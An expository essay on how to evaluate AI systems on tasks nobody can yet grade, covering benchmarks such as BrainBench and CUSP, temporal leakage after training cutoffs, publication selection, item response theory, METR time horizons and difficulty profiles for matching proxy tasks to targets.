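*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts in the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each abstract is paired with a copy in which the findings have been changed, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase, while the background and methods stay the same. Test-takers saw both versions and had to pick the real one. On 200 such pairs, 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4% and 15 language models averaged 81.4%. The human average rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item were counted.

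The models did not answer in words. The researchers calculated how surprising each version was to the model, a quantity called *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here t is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i, given the tokens before it. A model that assigned every token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

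The false abstract contains a planted error, so a model might identify it by noticing the edit. When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences that differed, accuracy fell sharply, so the models were also using the background and methods. But the neuroscientists knew their results when they wrote the background and methods, and may have introduced the theory that their data supported, a hint that someone planning the experiment would not have.

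Luo and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts. They compared each passage's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it, since text that is hard to compress but that a model predicts easily has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed signs of memorisation, but BrainBench did not. However, for models with known training data, papers inside and outside that data gave similar results, so the check can't rule out that a paper appeared once in a model's training data. The team got better evidence by training a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items. This model also beat the experts.

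How difficult an item was for people correlated only weakly with how difficult it was for models (0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another). A neuroscientist's opinion about which results are hard to predict would therefore be a poor guide to choosing proxy tasks for a model. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text in reverse order also did very well, so a high score does not require anything like a scientist's reasoning from method to result.

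*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can predict which of two AI research ideas will work better. Each pair came from a conference paper that had compared the two ideas on at least three benchmarks, and at least one idea in each pair was newer than the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of the 1,585 pairs. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool that searched earlier papers, it was right on 77%. On 45 of the pairs, the trained system was right 29 times and the majority vote of five specialists was right 22 times, but with so few pairs the difference could be luck.

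The untrained model's 52% is better than it looks, because the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and marked it wrong if its two answers disagreed. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, for instance, it was right on 65% of the others. The specialists answered each pair only once, so the rule didn't apply to them.

Later work suggests training and background information matter as much as the choice of model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for the task matched or beat frontier models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 records of AI experiments that took more than 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in the same set-up raised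 the correlation between their ranking of untried changes and the true ranking by 0.27. This could help more than switching models.

Outside AI research, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines, dating from January 2024 to March 2026. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did on the advances after its cutoff.

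| Question | GPT-5.4's result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four approaches will achieve the advance? | 79% right | 25% |
| Will the advance happen by a given date? | 49% right | 50% |
| How could somebody achieve it? | 5.0 out of 10, as marked by a language model | – |
| When will it become public? | Half of the predictions at least 6.5 months too late | – |

The first kind of question reveals that the advance is achievable. GPT-5.4 was good at picking the method when given that hint, but without it the model could not tell real findings from altered ones, a task on which always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

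For example, one question asked whether anyone would show by December 2025 that a class of opioid compounds strengthened morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. This was sensible, since most findings that specific never appear. But the question existed only because somebody had published the finding, and about 43% of the yes-or-no questions were of that kind. The 49% score is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 would do on questions that scientists ask before they know the answer.

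### Models that know nothing after 1930

All these tests extend only a few months or years ahead, and most papers resemble the ones before them. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing it on later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. So far they have measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events are to the model. Surprise rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The model can also write very simple computer programs after seeing a few examples.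 Given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Attempts at real discoveries have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports on one by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually produced only plausible-sounding physics. Even that success owed something to hindsight. Physicists in 1900 had many puzzles and didn't know which would matter, whereas the prompt directed the model to one that did.

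Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult, because old books contain modern introductions and archives record wrong dates. An early version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the full version has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to Hla's documentation, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, his standard model was trained on some text from after 1900, so he trained a separate one without it. Modern tools can also introduce later material. Levine and colleagues found that AI systems for reading scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts, and the early version of talkie wrote in listicles after training with a modern model as judge.

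*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For several historical models, surprise began to rise around the training cutoff, as it should. But the test is biased towards events that a modern model can recall, so it may miss leaks about obscure ones, which could include scientific results.

A historical model also differs from the model people want to judge. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computing as talkie. It did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. If a small model trained on badly scanned text fails to discover relativity, we learn very little about whether a much stronger model could make a comparable discovery today.

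Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that general relativity required a different ability. Einstein had too few observations to infer the theory from patterns in data, and he could not deduce its axioms because axioms are where deduction starts. Zahavy thinks language models lack the means to make that leap to new axioms. AI's mathematical results since then make it harder to defend a firm limit of this kind. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan regards AI's disproof of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May 2026 as a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature. Still, if Zahavy is right about how relativity arose, a good score on BrainBench is weak evidence that a model can make discoveries of that kind.

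### How answers leak

A model may have learned about events after its stated cutoff, because companies state a cutoff to tell users when the model's knowledge becomes unreliable. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose stated cutoff was October 2023. They asked it for the date of President Biden's meeting with President Xi that year, and it identified no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

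Updates can give a model knowledge of events after its original cutoff, for instance if a company keeps training it on recent user feedback. A model's hidden instructions can also add such knowledge. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or using only events after the model's release.

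Search tools are harder to control because people edit web pages without changing the dates on them, and search engines rank old pages using newer data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, an association that dates from the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A safer method is to search a fixed archive with reliable dates, using software built without data from later events.

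A question can also reveal its own answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and a tester uses the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could be known in 2025 is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered from the grading date. They advise keeping a question only if the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by that date.

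Writing questions from news reports causes a similar problem, because reporters rarely cover things that didn't happen. One set written this way included a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set are ones nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers could get over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts.

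Scientific results often appear as preprints months before a journal publishes them. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of tasks from biomedical papers, therefore dates each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which ruled out 95 candidates. Earlier studies had found that models told to ignore what they learned after a certain date use it anyway, so the benchmark does not rely on such instructions. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses a stricter method that splits a model's reasoning into separate claims, checks when each one became known, and allows only the verified ones into the final forecast.

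In mathematics, a new paper may contain a result that follows easily from older ones. LemmaBench rewrites lemmas from recent preprints so that each makes sense by itself. For arXivMath, a language model writes questions from the abstracts of new preprints, and another step checks the full paper for signs that the answer follows from earlier work. Jenne and colleagues report that in a review of 20 arXivMath questions after initial filtering, 30% were still potentially answerable from work the papers cited.

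That is only six questions, so the share in the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Suppose it is 30% and a model answers all of those correctly. If the model scores 65% overall, it is right on only half of the questions that needed something new, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65. In response to the warning, Jenne and colleagues screened the conjectures in OpenConjecture a second time, which removed 337 of 2,261.

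### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The usual way to detect leaks is to check whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. On many scientific tests, the difference is small. GPT-5.4 scored only about one percentage point higher on CUSP's yes-or-no questions from before its cutoff, and four points higher on the multiple-choice ones. In *PreScience* (2026), where models describe what a coming paper will contribute, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 5.71 in the month before its cutoff to 5.60 in the month after. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) found no significant change when models predicted which drug targets would reach clinical trials, although companies had announced some of the later trials before the cutoff, which could have hidden a drop.

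*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports another test, in which models forecast whether large cancer trials would finish or stop early. The score was the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen stopped trial as likelier to stop than a randomly chosen completed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores fell sharply on trials decided after GPT-5.5's cutoff, from 0.84 to 0.65 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.90 to 0.72 for Claude.

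The models may have remembered the earlier trials, or the later ones may have been harder. Claude's results somewhat support the second explanation. Its cutoff was later than GPT-5.5's, so it could have read about some of the later outcomes, yet it also did worse on the later trials. On the 43 trials decided after Claude's cutoff, its score rose again to 0.82, though only nine of them had stopped. Eight of the nine stopped for reasons such as funding, recruitment or drug supply, which would be hard to predict from the medicine alone.

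Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that comparing a model's scores before and after a date cannot settle whether it has seen the answers. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have seen the answers. Four still scored so much better on the earlier half of the questions that they failed the usual check for leakage. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge is less useful for later questions. Scores can therefore drop without a leak, and a real leak can go unnoticed if the later questions are easier.

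Small leaks can have large effects. In Zhang and Stadie's model, leaked information moves a forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0, for no leak, to 1, for complete memorisation. The leak multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w, and the standard Brier score squares the error, so the leak removes a share w(2 − w) of the penalty on an honest forecast. If an honest forecast gives 60% to an event that happens, the penalty is 0.4², or 0.16. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 80% and the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.04. The gain is greatest for surprising outcomes, because honest forecasts receive the largest penalties on them.

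Measuring leaks requires information from outside the test. One method is to check for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, assuming that ability without leaked answers changes gradually. Another is to compare the model with a second one that cannot have seen any of the answers. If the first model's average penalty rises by 0.05 across its cutoff and the second model's rises by 0.03 over the same questions, the leak lowered the first model's average penalty on the earlier questions by about 0.02. This works only if the second model's knowledge becomes outdated in the same way. If the second model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the leak will look larger than it is.

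Testing models on later questions can also change which one looks best. In *Proof of Time* (2026), where models predicted which papers would win awards, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 17.7 points after its cutoff while several others gained more than ten.

### Published results are a selected sample

Even a test with no leaks covers only finished, published studies. Journals favour clear results, and test builders filter further. Wen and colleagues dropped pairs that ended in a tie, and Luo and colleagues wanted alterations that changed an abstract's main finding.

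Suppose 40% of the experiments in a field give a clear result, and a model predicts those correctly 80% of the time and the rest 55% of the time. It is right on 65% of all experiments. If journals publish 90% of the clear results and 20% of the others, clear results make up 75% of the literature. The model then scores 74% on published work, nine points higher than on all experiments, because journals publish more of the results it predicts well.

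Wen and colleagues partly tested for this with 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had tried out for another study. Their system scored 63.6% on these, compared with 77% on published pairs. Selection may explain some of the difference, but the subject may too, because the unpublished ideas concerned language processing and the system had scored only 64.4% on the 45 published pairs from that field.

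*TasteVal* (2026) avoids the publication filter by using experiments that AI systems and people proposed and the researchers then ran. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 of these experiments, whether the scores were good or bad. The researchers also repeated 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. The results varied enough that even a perfect forecaster would have had an average error of at least 0.211 on the researchers' scale. A published paper often reports a single outcome, which makes it hard to tell a poor forecast from an unlucky one.

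### Completed projects as tests of research judgement

Predicting a result is only one part of research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, focuses on judgements such as how much an experiment reveals about a future AI system, or how strongly ten papers support a conclusion when they all share an assumption. The paper calls these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's opinions are wrong in systematic ways.

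One proposal is to use research that people completed after a model's training cutoff, because such projects involved the same kinds of judgement as tasks nobody can check, and their outcomes are now known. A tester could give an AI agent a project's notes, code and meeting records up to some point, have it continue the work, and compare it with the people who did the original research. Non-experts could also try to reach the known result with an agent's help, which would show how best to organise and review such work.

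A finished project provides results only for the experiments its researchers ran. If an agent proposes a different experiment, nobody knows what would have happened, and marking the proposal wrong because it differs from the original would reward imitation. The tester could run the new experiment, but that gives up the main advantage of using finished work.

The answer key can also be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, the medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light. A test based on the physics papers of 1880 would have marked belief in the aether as correct. Waiting longer gives scientists time to correct such errors, but leaves fewer projects that are both new to a model and old enough to trust.

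Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, which makes more results available. About 71% of the yes-or-no questions in CUSP concern advances from before GPT-5.4's cutoff, but none concern advances from before the cutoff of the older GPT-4o. As with talkie, the drawback is that a method that works for a weak model may fail for a strong one.

All these tests are best suited to empirical questions that someone will soon answer, such as which of two training methods will work better. New papers keep supplying similar questions, which a tester can use to update the estimate. The tests are less suited to an experiment whose result may never be published, and even less to a question that would take fifty years to answer.

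Some claims, such as the estimates for the Great Lakes without the Seaway, will never have a result to compare with. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can safely and directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI system either. Researchers can ask a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but if those tests do not measure honesty well, the model could predict every result correctly and still be wrong about whether the system is honest.

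## Comparing difficulty when one set of tasks cannot be graded

Weighting proxy tasks to resemble the targets requires a measure of difficulty that works on both, and the standard measure needs graded answers. It comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to put questions and candidates on the same scale. In one common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

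Here θ is the solver's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the task separates strong solvers from weak ones. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a solver with ability 1 succeeds on 73% of tasks with difficulty 0 and 27% of tasks with difficulty 2. With a = 2, the rates are 88% and 12%.

Analysts estimate a task's difficulty, b, from the pattern of right and wrong answers, but answers to the target tasks are ungraded. A model that attempts 50 open conjectures produces 50 attempted proofs whether b is 1 or 10. Until somebody grades the proofs, both values fit the data equally well.

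Exam boards have a similar problem when two classes take different exams, because a low average could mean a hard exam or a weak class. They solve it by putting some of the same questions in both exams. Suppose each question's difficulty is measured relative to the average ability of the class that took it, and the shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.2 for the first class and −0.3 for the second. The questions are identical, so the second class's average ability must be 0.5 higher. Adding 0.5 to every difficulty on the second exam puts all the questions on one scale, including those that only one class saw.

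Proxy and target tasks can't share a question, because it would have to be both gradable and ungradable. Exam boards can also link exams through candidates who take both. A model can attempt both sets of tasks, but this method requires grades on both sets. A bridging case is the closest thing to a shared question, though tasks that soon become checkable may be easier than those that never do. People therefore compare difficulty using things they can measure without an answer key, and test on gradable tasks how well these measurements predict failure.

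### Human time and expert ratings

One substitute is the time a task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, which took anywhere from one second to 30 hours. The study came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It put the times into a version of the formula above:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

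Here t is the human time and h is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The logarithm of human time replaces b, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over models, but it is a much poorer guide to how one model will do on one task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that, even after allowing for human time, different models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38, so something other than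 length makes tasks hard for models in general. Part of it may be "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, since models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

The human times are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Errors of that size matter because they change how likely a model is to succeed. Models' horizons for 80% success are roughly a fifth as long as those for 50% success. A model with that pattern has a 50% chance of completing a task whose recorded length equals its 50% horizon, but only a 28% chance if the task really takes three times as long as recorded.

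When nobody had completed a task, METR's researchers estimated its length. They could test these estimates only on tasks that somebody had finished, where 80% were within a factor of four. That is only slightly less accurate than timing one person, and it is encouraging because experts can also estimate the length of target tasks. However, nobody knows how accurate the estimates would be for an open conjecture, and First Proof's contributors had little success predicting which of their problems AI would solve.

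Whose time we use also matters. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same software issues, and that the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for failed human attempts would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%. However, most failed attempts at an open problem are never recorded.

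Even exact human times would not convert evenly into difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose roughly with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Target tasks that would take people weeks are beyond the range of this estimate, and METR calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

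*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added longer tasks and more tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many target tasks are more like designing evaluations or scoring arguments than like coding, so a time horizon measured on code could overstate how well a model would do on target tasks that take people just as long.

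Another approach measures difficulty by the share of people who succeed. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) takes questions with recorded human results, estimates the share p of the world's population that would answer each one correctly, and defines the question's difficulty as −log p. With base-10 logarithms, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer has difficulty 3. If nobody can solve a problem yet, p is zero and the difficulty is infinite, so all unsolved problems look equally hard.

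Experts can instead rate difficulty directly, but what people find hard can be a poor guide to what models find hard, as the BrainBench results showed.

### Disagreement, confidence and effort

A model's own answers are evidence of how hard the target tasks are for it. Suppose it answers a question ten times and gives its most common answer six times. If the question has only one correct answer, at most six of the ten attempts are right. Averaging this share over a set of such questions gives an upper limit on the model's accuracy without any grading, so if the average is 70%, at most 70% of the attempts are correct.

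There is no corresponding lower limit, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The method is also hard to apply to proofs and essays, since someone has to decide whether two long answers are equivalent.

Agreement between models is better evidence, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%, so when they agree they are right 84% of the time. If their results have a correlation of 0.73, they are right only about 73% of the time when they agree, barely more often than one model alone. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' success rates across tasks. That correlation partly reflects the wide range of difficulty in their tasks, so it may be lower for tasks that are equally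 hard.

We can also ask the model how hard it finds a task. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models attempt questions from 38 tasks and rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other things from 1 to 10. It used AUROC, the same kind of score as in the cancer-trial forecasts, to measure how well each rating predicted failure. For confidence, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

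Another rating was usually a better predictor than confidence. On the harder tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 0.067 for commercial models and 0.089 for openly available ones. Models were persistently overconfident, but their effort ratings were less optimistic. Effort was the best predictor on tasks that required a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence were better on tasks that mainly required recall. Two sets of tasks with the same average confidence could therefore differ in difficulty if one required more reasoning.

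Combining all seven ratings beat confidence alone by more, with a gain of 0.107 for commercial models and 0.169 for the others on the harder tasks. This required a program trained on graded answers, since averaging the ratings did worse than confidence alone. Anyone applying such a program to target tasks has to assume that they match the graded tasks in how the ratings relate to accuracy.

These effort ratings are the models' own descriptions, and the amount of work a model does can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 had abandoned the task too early in 16 of 32 failed attempts, while 12 of 31 failures by the older GPT-4 involved repeating actions that had already failed. Because a failed attempt can be very short or very long, matching two sets of tasks by the computing a model used would not ensure that they were equally hard.

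### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single difficulty b with a profile of 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and how unusual the task is. The method, ADeLe, scores each demand from 0 to 5 or more using a written guide with three example questions for every level. GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its scores correlated on average at 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

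This profile, unlike b, does not depend on how anyone answered the question, so a rater can produce one for a target task. Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate program for each of 15 language models to predict which questions that model would get right. Each program used the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The table shows the programs' average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate language models.

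| Questions to predict | Demand profiles | A language model trained on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks it was trained on | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | Much lower than on familiar tasks |

The 0.75 figure matters most for someone with target tasks, because those tasks will usually come from a different source than the proxies. Accuracy fell most for reasoning models, which people are also most likely to use on hard questions that nobody can check.

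Zhou and colleagues blame two gaps in the training data. Many benchmarks covered different ranges of demands, so the questions left out of training could be unlike anything the program had seen. There were also too few extremely hard questions, and the best models had a fair chance of success even at level 5. The range of demands matters because the same model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*.

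This method is less reliable for open problems. A difficult exam question that takes an afternoon and a famous conjecture that has gone unsolved for a century could both receive the top rating of "5 or more". Raters may also misjudge what an unsolved problem requires, because nobody knows the solution. For example, a conjecture about whole numbers might need a tool from geometry that no rater thought of.

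### Why one number is not enough

A task can be hard because the solver lacks some knowledge, the reasoning is long, the solution needs an idea few people would have, or the question is unclear. So two tasks with the same failure rate may need different remedies.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, studied the effect of missing knowledge using 15 professional tasks, each paired with a short document of private rules. Claude Opus 4.8 failed all 75 attempts without the documents and passed 51 of 75 with them, given the same task instructions. One task was to add up the cost of a product's parts. Its document specified a 12% overhead charge at every level of assembly and a price of zero for any part whose price was missing. The model passed all five attempts with this document. When the researchers changed the overhead to 15% and altered two other rules, it failed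 all five.

A few kilobytes of text made adding up those parts easy, but nobody can write an equivalent document for an open conjecture that the model never solves. If we counted only failures without the document, the two tasks would look equally hard. Many of the failures also happened because the tasks were poorly specified, like the question about metal fatigue in Humanity's Last Exam. A competent accountant who didn't have the document might reasonably estimate a missing price instead of using zero. On three of the 15 tasks, the model failed every time even with the document, so something besides missing rules must have made those hard.

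Tasks can be hard for reasons unrelated to their subject. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of a dog that fails an intelligence test partly because it can't read. Tian and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested a second model, Qwen3.6-Plus. It failed all ten attempts at two of the tasks when it had to find and write files as an agent. When they put the rules and data into an ordinary conversation, with a smaller set of contracts for one of the tasks, it passed all 20 attempts. The model could apply the rules, so its trouble was probably with handling files, using tools or formatting the output.

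Human difficulty can match perfectly while difficulty for models does not. In this invented example, experts need about three hours for every task.

| What the task needs | Expert time | Share of proxy tasks | Share of target tasks | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure fact | 3 hours | 80% | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| A new idea | 3 hours | 20% | 80% | 30% | 60% |

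Model A scores 78% on the proxies but 42% on the targets, while Model B scores 52% and 58%. Someone who matched the sets by expert time would overestimate A's accuracy on the targets by 36 points and choose the wrong model. No single value of b for each task could describe these results, because the tasks that need a new idea are harder for A and easier for B.

Questions that are hard for one model can be easier for another. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) had six models write questions about what a piece of code would output, aiming for questions that they could answer and their rivals could not. Some models wrote questions that favoured themselves. Proxy tasks written by a model may therefore be easier for that model than the target tasks are.

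### A procedure for comparing two sets

Someone comparing proxies with targets can begin by profiling both sets in the same way, recording each task's rated demands, an estimate of how long it would take a person, and how often the model repeats its most common answer. Raters should not know which tasks have an answer key, because they might assume that unsolved tasks are harder. They should also rate the proxies without seeing the solutions, since a problem can look easy once they know its solution.

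The next step is to check that the profiles overlap. Checking every combination of ratings is infeasible, because 18 demands with six levels each produce about 100 trillion combinations. Burden points out that the number of test items needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. But Zhou and colleagues found that six of the demands predicted success about as well as all 18. Grouping the levels of each of those six into low, medium and high leaves 729 combinations, many of which will contain no tasks from either set.

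Where the profiles overlap, we can reweight the proxies to match the targets. This method is worth testing on tasks with known answers before we trust the result. A tester can set aside one whole benchmark as if nobody could grade it, predict the model's score from the other benchmarks, and compare the prediction with the real score. If the prediction is off by 15 points, we have little reason to expect a smaller error on the targets. The test is most useful when the benchmark set aside is much harder than the others, since the targets probably will be too.

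The tester should then separately report the targets that no proxy resembles. Suppose 35 of 50 target tasks have similar proxies, and the reweighted estimate for those 35 is 70%, or about 24 or 25 correct answers. The model could get all or none of the other 15 right, so its accuracy on all 50 could be anywhere from 49% to 79%, even if the estimate for the 35 is exactly right. Reporting 70% for all 50 would assume that the model does equally well on tasks unlike any it has been tested on.

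## What the cases share: arguments for a match and the objections to them

Difficulty profiles and reweighting can bring proxy tasks closer to the targets, but nobody can grade the targets to see whether the match is close enough. Anyone who relies on a proxy score therefore relies on an argument that the source does about as well on the targets as on the proxies. The table shows what support each of the seven ways of building proxies offers for this argument.

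| Proxy tasks | Who knows the answer | What the builder holds equal | What still differs | How researchers tested the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed questions | The analyst, from records or data due soon | The experts, their field and the question format | Somebody measures the seeds' true values, while many targets never get one | Split the seeds; in rare cases, waited for the targets' true values |
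| Planted solutions | The builder, who chose the solution first | The recipe for generating problems | Planting favours problems with many solutions | Proofs for some colouring problems; solving times for logic formulas |
| Planted errors | Whoever inserted the error | The surrounding code, report or model | How the error arose | Compared them with known natural errors |
| Expert questions | Specialists | A non-expert's inability to judge the answer | People already have the knowledge, often in print | Tried the same supervision methods on other tasks and larger models |
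| Solved but unpublished problems | The mathematician who solved the problem | The kind of research, and the lack of a published answer | A fairly short human proof exists | Only a loose comparison with scores on open problems |
| Open problems with a reliable check | Nobody | The lack of a known solution | The answer has a form that a program can check | No direct test |
| Results published after training | The researchers who published them | What the model could have known | Somebody could get the result and chose to publish it | Compared them with a few unpublished results |

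Only some planted colouring problems come with a proof of a match. Almost everything else in the last column compares one set of checkable tasks with another. For example, researchers compared planted bugs with natural bugs that somebody had already found. To extend these comparisons to tasks nobody can check, people use four main arguments, often in combination.

### Both sets come from the same process

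The simplest argument is that checked and unchecked tasks have a common origin:

1. One process produced both the proxy tasks and the target tasks.
2. Whatever made some of them checkable has nothing to do with whether the source answers correctly.
3. So the source is as likely to be right on the targets as on the proxies.

If a tester picks tasks at random and pays to have them checked, the second premise holds by design. Otherwise it is usually false, because tasks don't become checkable at random, and often they are checkable because they are easier.

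In an invented example, mathematicians raise 1,000 questions in their work, 300 moderately hard and 700 very hard. Ten years later, they have settled 240 of the moderately hard questions and 10 of the very hard ones. A model can answer 70% of the moderately hard questions and 2% of the very hard ones.

| | Moderately hard | Very hard | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled questions | 240 | 10 | 67% |
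| Unsettled questions | 60 | 690 | 7% |

All 1,000 questions came from the same people doing the same work, and nobody altered any of them for the test. The 60-point gap comes entirely from which questions people managed to settle.

Software has a milder version of this problem. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes testing an AI agent on 18 issues, or requested changes, from two open-source projects. The researchers could use only issues whose human solution came with tests, and they warn that such issues may be more clearly defined than typical ones.

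A defender of the argument can reply that a common origin still rules out many differences, such as those in subject and wording, and leaves only the effect of selection to estimate. This is a good reply when the selection is known, as with a planted colouring, whose builder can calculate how planting changes the mix of problems. Mathematicians could learn something about the selection of conjectures by fixing the sample early. They could choose 100 new conjectures today, record a model's answer to each, and in ten years report both its score on the settled conjectures and the number still unsettled. If 75 were unsettled, readers would know that the score covered only a quarter of the sample.

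### The source cannot tell which tasks are checked

The next argument concerns the source's behaviour instead of the tasks' history:

1. The source cannot tell checked tasks from unchecked ones.
2. A source that cannot tell them apart treats them the same way.
3. A source that treats them the same way is right equally often on both.

The last step does not follow. A student who can't tell a provable conjecture from an unprovable one may work equally hard on both, but will prove only the provable one.

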